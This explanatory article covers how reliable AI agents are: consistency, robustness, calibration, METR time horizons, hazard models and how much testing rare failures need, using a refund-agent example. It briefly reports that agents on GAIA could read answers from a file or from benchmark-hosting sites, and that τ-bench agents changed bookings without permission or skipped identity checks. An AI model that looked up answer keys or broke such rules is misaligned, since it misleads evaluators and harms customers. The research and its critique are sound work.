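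These models are fairly small by the standards of late 2026. Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* covers 18 models, including stronger ones, on routine business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with a pass^5 of 52%, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, reached 33%. Even under the most lenient scoring, GPT-5.5 reached only about 60%, which suggests that most of its failures were on tasks it could rarely or never solve. Toloka designed the test itself and sells data to AI developers.

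### Twelve measures of fifteen models

The shop needs to know more than whether an agent will succeed again. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries judge reliability, and chose twelve measures in four groups: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They applied the measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

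The experiments used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings, cancel flights and pay refunds. It solves a task if the airline's database ends up in the correct state.

Results like these depend on a correct answer key. Another team had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answers in the key, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Agents were generally more accurate on these tasks than on the full set, and their predictability and safety scores were almost always higher. This is because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the key is wrong. Consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably. This makes sense for consistency, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five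 times still counts as consistent even if it is marked wrong each time.

The problem with GAIA was that agents could read the answers in a file in their working directory or look them up on websites that host the benchmark, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website with the full results. The team blocked these routes for the final version of the study.

Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where the provider allowed it. They also had the agents repeat the tasks with reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats. The table compares one of the oldest models with a recent one and gives the range across all 15. Each value is an average over the two benchmarks, and 1 is the best possible score.

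| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | All 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 71.1% | 16.7% to 80.0% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.55 to 0.87 |
| Similar mix of actions | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.90 |
| Similar order of actions | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Similar use of resources | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.68 to 0.81 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 to 1.00 |
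| Robustness to changed formats | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.36 to 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.54 to 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.82 | 0.43 to 0.84 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Mildness of violations | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.39 to 0.88 |

Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. Correcting for the small number of runs lowers these scores to about 0.44 and 0.84. At 0.44, two runs of the same task end differently 28% of the time. *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, had earlier given a much lower range of 30% to 75%. The original formula mistakenly gave a score of zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. The team corrected it after four readers pointed out the mistake.

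Claude 3 Haiku's results were more consistent than GPT-5.5's, but mainly because it nearly always failed. Outcome consistency is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

Two of the measures compare trajectories, one by their mix of actions and the other by their sequence. Princeton's *Methodology* explains that both use only successful runs, since an agent can fail in many unrelated ways. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the courier's page, requests a photograph and pays. On the next run it checks the courier's page before looking up the order. The mix of actions is identical, so the mix score is 1. The sequence score depends on how many actions you have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Here you have to replace two of the four actions, so the score is 0.5. All 15 models scored higher for mix than for sequence, which means they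 tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but arranged them differently.

The amount of work also varied. GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 for use of resources, which means that quantities such as cost, time and number of calls typically had a standard deviation of about a third of their average. This matters to a company that has to budget for an agent or promise its customers a quick reply.

### Rewording, broken tools and changed formats

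Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy after a change divided by its accuracy before it. If an agent solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 72% after rewording, its score is 0.90. The score is capped at 1, even if the agent does better after the change.

Most agents coped well with changed formats. In τ-bench, for example, the researchers renamed the field "flight_number" to "flightNumber", replaced 14:00 with 2:00 PM and wrapped the database's replies in an extra layer of structure. These changes are realistic but mild, and the researchers note that they left out harder cases, such as a new version of a whole interface.

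In the test with faulty tools, the software interfered with 20% of tool calls, producing timeouts, server errors and similar faults. According to the published pseudocode, it then automatically retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls. The scores close to 1 are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would handle a payment system that is down for an hour.

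All 15 models lost more accuracy from reworded tasks than from tool faults. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o, an older model, rewrite each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing words. The loss was generally greater on GAIA than on τ-bench. They suggest this is because a customer's request in τ-bench allows only a few sensible tool calls however it is worded, while a slightly different reading of an open question in GAIA can start a completely different web search.

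However, some of the rewritten tasks were not equivalent to the originals. One task in the paper asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewritten version already mentions France and Paris, which removes a step. Another asks about "the capital city where eiffel tower is", which is a slightly different question. Some of the measured effect may therefore come from changes in meaning.

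### Confidence and broken rules

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They grouped answers with similar confidence and compared each group's stated confidence with its actual success rate. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap between the two. Claude 3 Haiku's stated confidence was off by 64 percentage points on average, and GPT-5.5's by 11.

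An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop decide which claims to send to a human. The discrimination score is the chance that the agent was more confident about a randomly chosen success than about a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. No model scored above 0.75, and on GAIA scores had not noticeably improved in recent models. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

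An outside reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of scientific papers, objected that the wording of the question can affect a model's stated confidence. Rabanser and colleagues asked the agents how confident they were because ordinary customers can't see the models' internal probabilities, and because training a separate predictor would take many labelled examples. Their scores describe what a customer would get by asking the agent, and other methods might do better.

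GPT-4o judged safety by checking each trajectory for rule violations. On τ-bench, these included changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check, giving in to a customer who wanted an exception, and charging or refunding the wrong amount. Wrong amounts were the most common violation. GPT-4o also rated each violation's severity as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

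GPT-5.5 broke a rule on about 4% of tasks, and the average severity of those violations was 0.55, slightly above medium. The overall safety score is 1 minus the product of these two figures, so GPT-5.5 scores 0.98 despite breaking a rule on about one task in 25. This is still a large improvement since 2024. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that this model broke a rule on 64% of the airline tasks, with an average severity of 0.70.

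These figures depend on the judgement of a language model. The reviewer on PREreview pointed out that nobody has fully established that model's accuracy, and Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge this. They also leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an average could hide catastrophic harm by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

### Will better agents be reliable anyway?

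The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. It rose from 0.69 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.84 for GPT-5.5, while accuracy more than quadrupled. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress in capability brought only small improvements in reliability. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, was already 0.92 for Claude 3 Haiku and had little room to rise.

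A more basic objection is that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, so developers might only need to make agents more capable. For consistency, arithmetic partly supports this, because an agent with an average success rate of a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)², which is 0.64 at a success rate of 90% and 0.96 at 99%. The Princeton data also give the objection some support. The four most accurate models, with success rates between 74.6% and 80.0%, had the four highest scores for outcome consistency, between 0.81 and 0.87, which is much higher than the minimum set by the formula.

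But the other measures didn't follow accuracy so closely. The most accurate model had a discrimination score of 0.54, tied for the lowest and barely better than guessing. It also lost a tenth of its accuracy after rewording, more than several weaker models lost. A shop that chose this agent for its success rate would get little warning of which refunds were wrong.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the distinction disappears at perfect accuracy, but argue that agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Until agents get there, it matters whether their failures follow a pattern, like those of the gift-card agent. For high-stakes work without supervision, the researchers think an agent would need to be right between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before the pattern stopped mattering. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for this. They expect each tenfold reduction in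 unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so they don't trust a straight line through their data, which would reach perfect reliability in about three years. Their data can't yet test this expectation, and the newest model in the study dates from May 2026.

Another objection is that two benchmarks, each with a single scaffold, are too narrow a basis for conclusions about agents in general. The evidence suggests that this is right about the specific values. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives it a consistency score of 0.61 on GAIA and 0.84 on τ-bench, a larger gap than the one between the best and worst models in the overall ranking. The scaffold can matter just as much. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. A shop therefore has to measure its agent's consistency on its own cases with its own scaffold,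 rather than look it up in a table. The general finding is better supported, since the programming tests showed the same inconsistency with different models, tasks and scaffolds.

### When different methods are harmless

It's also debatable whether consistency is always desirable. A writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be of little use. Variety can also help with harder work. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of its programming tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at temperature zero, with the same scaffold. Rabanser and colleagues respond that users can leave out the measures that don't suit their purpose. For example, a company that cares only about results could ignore the order of an agent's steps, though an auditor might want it checked.

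*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) examines which kinds of variation go together with failure. Yagubyan gave six models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending her an email, and ran each task ten times at a temperature of 1. The ten tools were simulations that always gave the same reply to the same request, so all variation came from the models.

The agents mostly chose the same tools in the same order. The average similarity of the tool sequences was 0.87, where 1 means identical. The agents varied more in the arguments they passed to each tool, such as search terms, dates and message text, which had an average overlap of 0.69. Their final messages to the user were identical less than 5% of the time, so a test that compares these messages word for word would report a change on almost every run.

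Vague requests such as "Get me ready for the investor call" reduced the overlap of arguments to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer tasks. The six models didn't differ significantly on this measure, so rewriting the shop's refund policy might improve consistency more than switching models.

Yagubyan also found that the combinations of model and task with the most similar tool sequences had a 90% success rate, compared with 61% for the rest. Variation in the arguments was not significantly related to success. He concludes that changes in the choice of tools are a warning sign and that changes in the arguments are benign.

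His grading explains some of this. He counted a run as correct only if the agent used all the required tools, so leaving one out both changed the sequence and made the run a failure. His checks on arguments accepted many variants that fit broad patterns. This is reasonable for a search term, because "Alice" and "alice" find the same person, but less reasonable for a refund, where one of the arguments is the amount.

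Yagubyan also reports that 60% of the first differences between runs occurred in the first two steps, and suggests that operators monitor only those two steps. But even the hardest tasks took three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run. An agent that makes fifty calls might go wrong much later.

### Medical orders that change between runs

In a hospital, an agent's tool-call arguments include the drug and the dose. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which an agent can order tests, request medication and refer patients to specialists. They ran 50 tasks five times each with two small models, at a temperature close to zero and at 0.7. They compared both the orders and how the benchmark scored them.

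| | Qwen3-4B, 0.05 | Qwen3-4B, 0.7 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.05 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an order on at least one run | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order present on some runs, absent on others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pairs of runs with different orders | 8% | 29% | 33% | 78% |

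The last row, the share of pairs that disagree, is the best one to compare with other studies because it doesn't rise with the number of runs. The counts in the rows above it would rise with ten runs instead of five, since more runs make it more likely that at least one will differ.

Formatting errors caused some of the missing orders. On three referral tasks, Qwen3-4B placed the referral on four runs, but on the fifth it wrote the request in an invalid format and repeated the mistake when it tried again. At the higher temperature, the Llama-3.1-8B agent usually declared itself finished without ordering anything. That was correct on some tasks, where the patient's results didn't call for an order, but the correct decision for each task was the same on all five runs.

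Other orders went to the wrong address. When Bellibatlu and colleagues sent the same referral to two addresses the agents had used, the record server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. The agents couldn't have noticed this because MedAgentBench doesn't forward orders to the server, and its software reports success for any order in a readable format.

The benchmark's scores missed much of the variation. In 38 cases across the four set-ups, the orders for a task differed between runs while the verdict stayed the same. In 36 of these, the agent failed all five runs. In the other two it always passed, and the orders differed only in the label attached to the same medical code. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in varying ways, but not that an agent that reliably passes a task changes what it orders for the patient. The models passed only 18% to 31% of their runs, and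 a more capable model might not vary like this.

Even so, the kind of failure matters to whoever has to deal with it. A missing referral and a wrong dose expose the patient to different risks, but a pass mark doesn't distinguish them. Similarly, a test that recorded only whether the refund agent passed or failed would treat a $4 refund and a $400 refund for the $40 kettle as the same result.

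## Can an agent's failures be foreseen?

If the refund agent mishandles one claim in ten, the shop would like to know which one before any money is paid out. Its engineers could try to predict failures from how long the task would take a person, the skills it requires, or the agent's own confidence. Task length is the best-studied of these predictors, but it works poorly for tasks as short as a refund.

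### Measuring tasks by human time

METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long a task can be before an agent's chance of success drops to a given level, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are usually several times faster than that on the tasks they complete. METR pays professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on every task, and software scores the results.

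For each agent, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success p to the human time t. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve gives a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by the same factor. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (2025) quoted these figures at the time. The odds therefore fell from four to one at 25 minutes to even at 137 minutes. That is about two and a half doublings, so each doubling divided the odds by roughly 1.8.

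Time horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4's was about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence. The update puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites the news site The Information. Faisal adds that the models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement.

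The individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason is a shortage of long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite METR (2026) introduced in January were eight hours or longer, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November update added longer tasks. The estimates also depend on how the data are analysed. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

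The estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3, and accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.

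METR's data are better evidence that agents are improving fast than that a particular agent will complete a particular ten-hour job. The tasks are also tidier than most work. They are mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with the time horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam converted the estimates from scores on another capability index, so part of the gap may come from the conversion.

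### Where length stops predicting success

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They fitted the shape of this relation to the data, and estimated each task's difficulty from how all the models did on it. Difficulty rose steadily with human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Their curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did on all twelve measures they tried.

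Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold improvements. The flat stretch is a practical problem for the shop, where an employee might settle a simple claim in three minutes and a complicated one in twenty. If refunds behave like METR's software tasks, that difference is almost no help in predicting which claim the agent will get wrong.

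Nguyen and Fithian also cite two studies in which the time a task takes a human was a poor predictor of success across all the tasks tested. METR found this for questions about videos, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found it for a broad range of economically useful tasks. A company can't assume that task length will predict success in its own business until it has checked.

Task length also doesn't reflect how many tasks an agent does. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Similarly, five hundred refund claims at five minutes each are five-minute tasks, even though they would keep a person busy for a week. If an agent had an independent 99% chance of handling each claim correctly, it would have less than a 1% chance of getting all five hundred right.

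### A constant risk of failure

To explain why success falls with length, Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human time that a task contains, provided it hasn't failed already. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate. If it is constant, the chance of completing a task of length t is

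S(t) = 2^(−t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance, since every additional T of length halves the chance of success. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance. An agent that succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks would succeed on 81% of two-hour tasks.

The formula can be turned round to give the longest task an agent can do with a chosen reliability r:

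t = T × log₂(1/r)

Suppose T is 10 hours. For 80% success, log₂(1/0.8) is 0.32, so tasks can be at most 3.2 hours long. On this model, a company that needs a "ten-hour agent" to be right 99 times in 100 should give it only tasks that would take a person less than about 9 minutes.

The model also predicts that every agent's 50% horizon will be 3.1 times its 80% horizon, but GPT-5's was 5.5 times as long. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 should have succeeded on 80% of 44-minute tasks, but METR put the limit for that success rate at 25 minutes. GPT-5 was less reliable on short tasks than the model predicted from its 50% horizon.

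Ord has since changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more general curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

This is the constant-hazard model when k is 1, but the hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6. At that value, the risk of failure per minute is less than half as high eight hours into a task as it is after one hour. The following figures compare the two curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

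| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 1-hour task | 93% | 84% |
| Success on a 10-hour task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% |
| Longest task with 80% success | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours |
| Longest task with 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

Under the falling-hazard (Weibull) curve, the 50% horizon should be 6.6 times the 80% horizon, which is closer to GPT-5's measured ratio. But Hamilton found that METR's own curve fits slightly better, and the two differ widely at high reliability: the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of METR's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

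METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because an agent with a true success rate of 99% fails so rarely. Rarer failures are even harder to measure.

### Errors that share a cause, and errors that agents fix

The constant-hazard model treats a task as a series of steps, each of which can independently cause the task to fail. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) lends this some support, observing that agents often struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. But repeated runs of a task failed at random far less often than independent step failures alone would produce.

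Nguyen and Fithian grouped runs by model and task, and found that 83% of the groups were unanimous (all successes or all failures). About 60% would be unanimous if each run were an independent draw with the chance of success that the baseline curve gives for a task of that length. METR reports something similar for GPT-5. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, "50%" reflects the analyst's uncertainty about whether the agent will consistently succeed or consistently fail, more than any randomness in the agent.

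A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the hazard appear to fall over time even if it is constant for each task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 10% risk. If the tasks last one hour, the average success rate is 70%. If they last two hours, it is 53%, whereas a constant 30% risk would give 49%. The risk appears to fall from 30% in the first hour to 24% in the second because a larger share of the runs that survive the first hour are on easy tasks. Ord's title describes the hazard as declining during a task, but METR's data record only whether a run succeeded, so they can't distinguish this explanation from one in which agents become less likely to fail as they work.

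Failures that share a cause depend less on the length of the task. If the refund agent misreads the policy at the start, the claim is already lost, however many steps follow. Multiplying the steps' success rates together would then overstate the risk of long tasks.

Agents can also notice and repair mistakes. Suppose a job has twenty steps, each with a 2% chance of an error. If any error makes the job fail, the agent succeeds 67% of the time. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, it succeeds 96% of the time. A programming agent can catch and fix errors by running its tests after each change, but a refund agent can't take back a payment once the customer has it. Two jobs of the same length may therefore carry very different risks, depending on how much of the work the agent can undo.

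### Predicting success from what a task demands

Measuring a task's difficulty by its length reduces every source of difficulty to one number. A claim may be hard because the policy is long, because the customer is evasive, or because she paid partly with a gift card and the agent has to divide a discount between two payments. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for rating these demands separately, called ADeLe (annotated demand levels).

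Zhou and colleagues rate tasks on 18 scales, which cover abilities such as reasoning and attention, several fields of knowledge, and features such as how unusual a task is. A written rubric describes each level of a scale, and a language model reads a task and assigns it a level on every scale. Zhou and colleagues then measured how 15 models' success fell as the demand on each scale rose. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, much as METR's 50% horizon is the length of task at which a model has a 50% chance of success.

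To predict individual results, the researchers trained a conventional statistical program on the demand levels of past tasks and whether the model had solved them. The program estimates the chance of success on a new task from its demand levels, without running the model. Microsoft, where some of the researchers worked, reported that these predictions were about 88% accurate for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. Accuracy was highest on new questions from familiar tasks, lower on kinds of task missing from the training data, and lowest on entire benchmarks that were missing. However, the demand levels had their greatest advantage on these unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks, compared with predictors that worked directly from the text of the question.

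This is probably because a predictor trained on text learns what difficult questions in its training data look like. If those questions all came from school mathematics, it has little basis for judging the difficulty of a refund claim. However, both can require careful arithmetic.

An accuracy of 88% needs to be compared with what guessing would achieve. If a model solves 80% of its tasks, someone who always predicts success is right 80% of the time but foresees no failures. ADeLe also rated questions that a model answers in a single response. For an agent, part of the difficulty appears only during the run, as when the courier's page contradicts the customer. The shop could rate the opening message of each claim, but it might have to rate the claim again after every reply.

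### What the agent's confidence is worth

The agent itself sees the whole conversation, so it could be in a better position to judge. How far its stated confidence helps the shop depends on both calibration (whether the numbers match the actual success rate) and discrimination (whether they are higher for successes than for failures). Consider three agents that each handle 100 claims and get 80 right:

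- Agent A states 80% confidence on every claim.
- Agent B states 60% on the 80 claims it gets right and 50% on the 20 it gets wrong.
- Agent C states 96% on 50 claims, of which it gets 48 right, and 64% on the other 50, of which it gets 32 right.

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Agent B's confidence separates them perfectly but is far too low on the claims it gets right and far too high on the rest. Agent C is well calibrated and discriminates moderately well. Its discrimination score, counting ties as half, is 0.75, equal to the best in Princeton's tests.

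The shop can use these numbers to decide when the agent should act and when it should ask. Suppose a mistaken decision costs L and having an employee check a claim costs c. If the agent's chance of being right is p, acting costs (1 − p) × L on average, so asking is cheaper whenever

p < 1 − c / L

If a check costs $4 and a mistake costs $40, the agent should ask the employee whenever its confidence is below 90%. If a mistake costs $200, the threshold rises to 98%. If the employee gets a share h of claims wrong, the threshold falls by h, because asking helps less. The following results apply this rule to the three agents, assuming a $40 mistake and an employee who makes no errors.

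| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims sent to the employee | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Mistakes that remain | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total cost | $400 | $400 | $280 |

Without any checks, each agent's 20 mistakes would cost $800. Agent B does badly here only because the rule treats its stated confidence as its actual chance of being right. If the shop tested the agent on old claims and noticed the pattern, it could set the threshold at 55%, send the employee only the 20 claims the agent got wrong, and pay $80. Adjusting the numbers can correct poor calibration like this, but it wouldn't help with Agent A, whose confidence doesn't distinguish its mistakes from its correct decisions.

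### A robot that asks which bowl

In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind used a language model to plan a robot's actions and had the robot ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. In one example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic bowl are on the counter. The model lists possible next actions as multiple-choice options and assigns each a probability, and the software discards options below a cut-off. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

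The researchers set the cut-off with a technique called conformal prediction, which doesn't require the model's probabilities to be well calibrated. The developer first collects situations in which the right action is known and records the probability the model gave that action. With 99 such situations and a target of 90%, she ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. In a new situation of the same kind, the right action will be among the remaining options at least 90% of the time. A poor model still meets the target, but it leaves more options open, so the agent has to ask more often.

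In simulations and on real robots, the method met its targets and generally needed less help than the alternatives Ren and colleagues tried. But the guarantee is an average over situations like those in the calibration set, so the success rate for microwaves alone could be below 90%. The guarantee no longer holds if the robot moves to a kitchen where the objects and people's habits are different. It also assumes that the person answers correctly. For the refund agent, the shop would have to collect new calibration cases whenever its policy or its customers changed, and in an open environment it might not notice these changes in time.

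### Do people see failures coming?

The agent's users and managers also form expectations, and these determine which jobs they give it. *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., *Nature*, 2024) compared how difficult people found problems such as additions and anagrams with how well three families of models solved them. The models generally did better on questions that people found easy, but even among these there was no level of difficulty at which the models made no mistakes or people reliably caught them. Older models had often avoided difficult questions, while newer ones more often gave plausible wrong answers, which the people checking frequently overlooked.

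Those models are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform. The study's concern with how people generalise remains more relevant. Someone who sees a person solve a hard problem can reasonably trust that person with an easier one, but the same inference is riskier with a language model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people revise their expectations about one question after seeing the answer to another. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them, because their good answers had led people to trust them on questions they handled badly.

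The wording of an answer also misleads people. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025), people read models' answers to multiple-choice questions and judged how likely each was to be correct. They overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. They judged better when the wording reflected the model's internal probability. An employee who reviews the refund agent's decisions might therefore judge them better from a tested confidence figure than from a long, fluent explanation of why the customer deserves a refund.

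Specialists misjudge agents too, sometimes in the opposite direction. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40. By early March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative, and the work week reported in November is close to the top of her range. Cotra was forecasting general ability, and had years of data showing a fairly regular trend. The shop's manager has to forecast individual claims, and has no such record until she writes down her predictions and compares them with what the agent did.

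## How much testing shows that serious failures are rare?

Even if the manager can't tell which claims the refund agent will get wrong, she can try to show that its worst mistakes are rare. Suppose her main fear is that the agent will give one customer's home address to another. The engineers run 300 test conversations, and the agent never does this. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that leaked an address in 1% of conversations would still have a 5% chance of passing.

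### The rule of three

If the agent fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three, and it works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean runs, the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the agent leaks an address in fewer than 1% of conversations. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 clean runs. If the shop handles 1,000 conversations a day, even a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean a leak every ten days on average.

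A single failure raises the limit by more than half. The engineers now have to include the chance of exactly one failure, so they solve

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 4.7/n. The same method works for larger numbers of failures.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Limit after 300 runs | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1.0% | 30,000 |
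| 1 | 4.7/n | 1.6% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 2.1% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 2.6% | 78,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 3.5% | 105,000 |

Good agents often fail such a test. An agent with a true leak rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 300 runs without a leak. If the engineers change a line of the instructions after each leak and start a new series, they will eventually get a clean one by luck. If the true rate is 1% and the changes make no difference, they have an even chance of a clean series within 14 attempts.

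### Hundreds of millions of miles

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the formula above, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

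Proving that the cars are better than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the following distances for deaths and for two kinds of event that happen more often.

| What the company wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
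| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the company wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. With much less driving, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of that size. At 5 billion miles, the company would have only an even chance of detecting a 20% improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles for an 80% chance.

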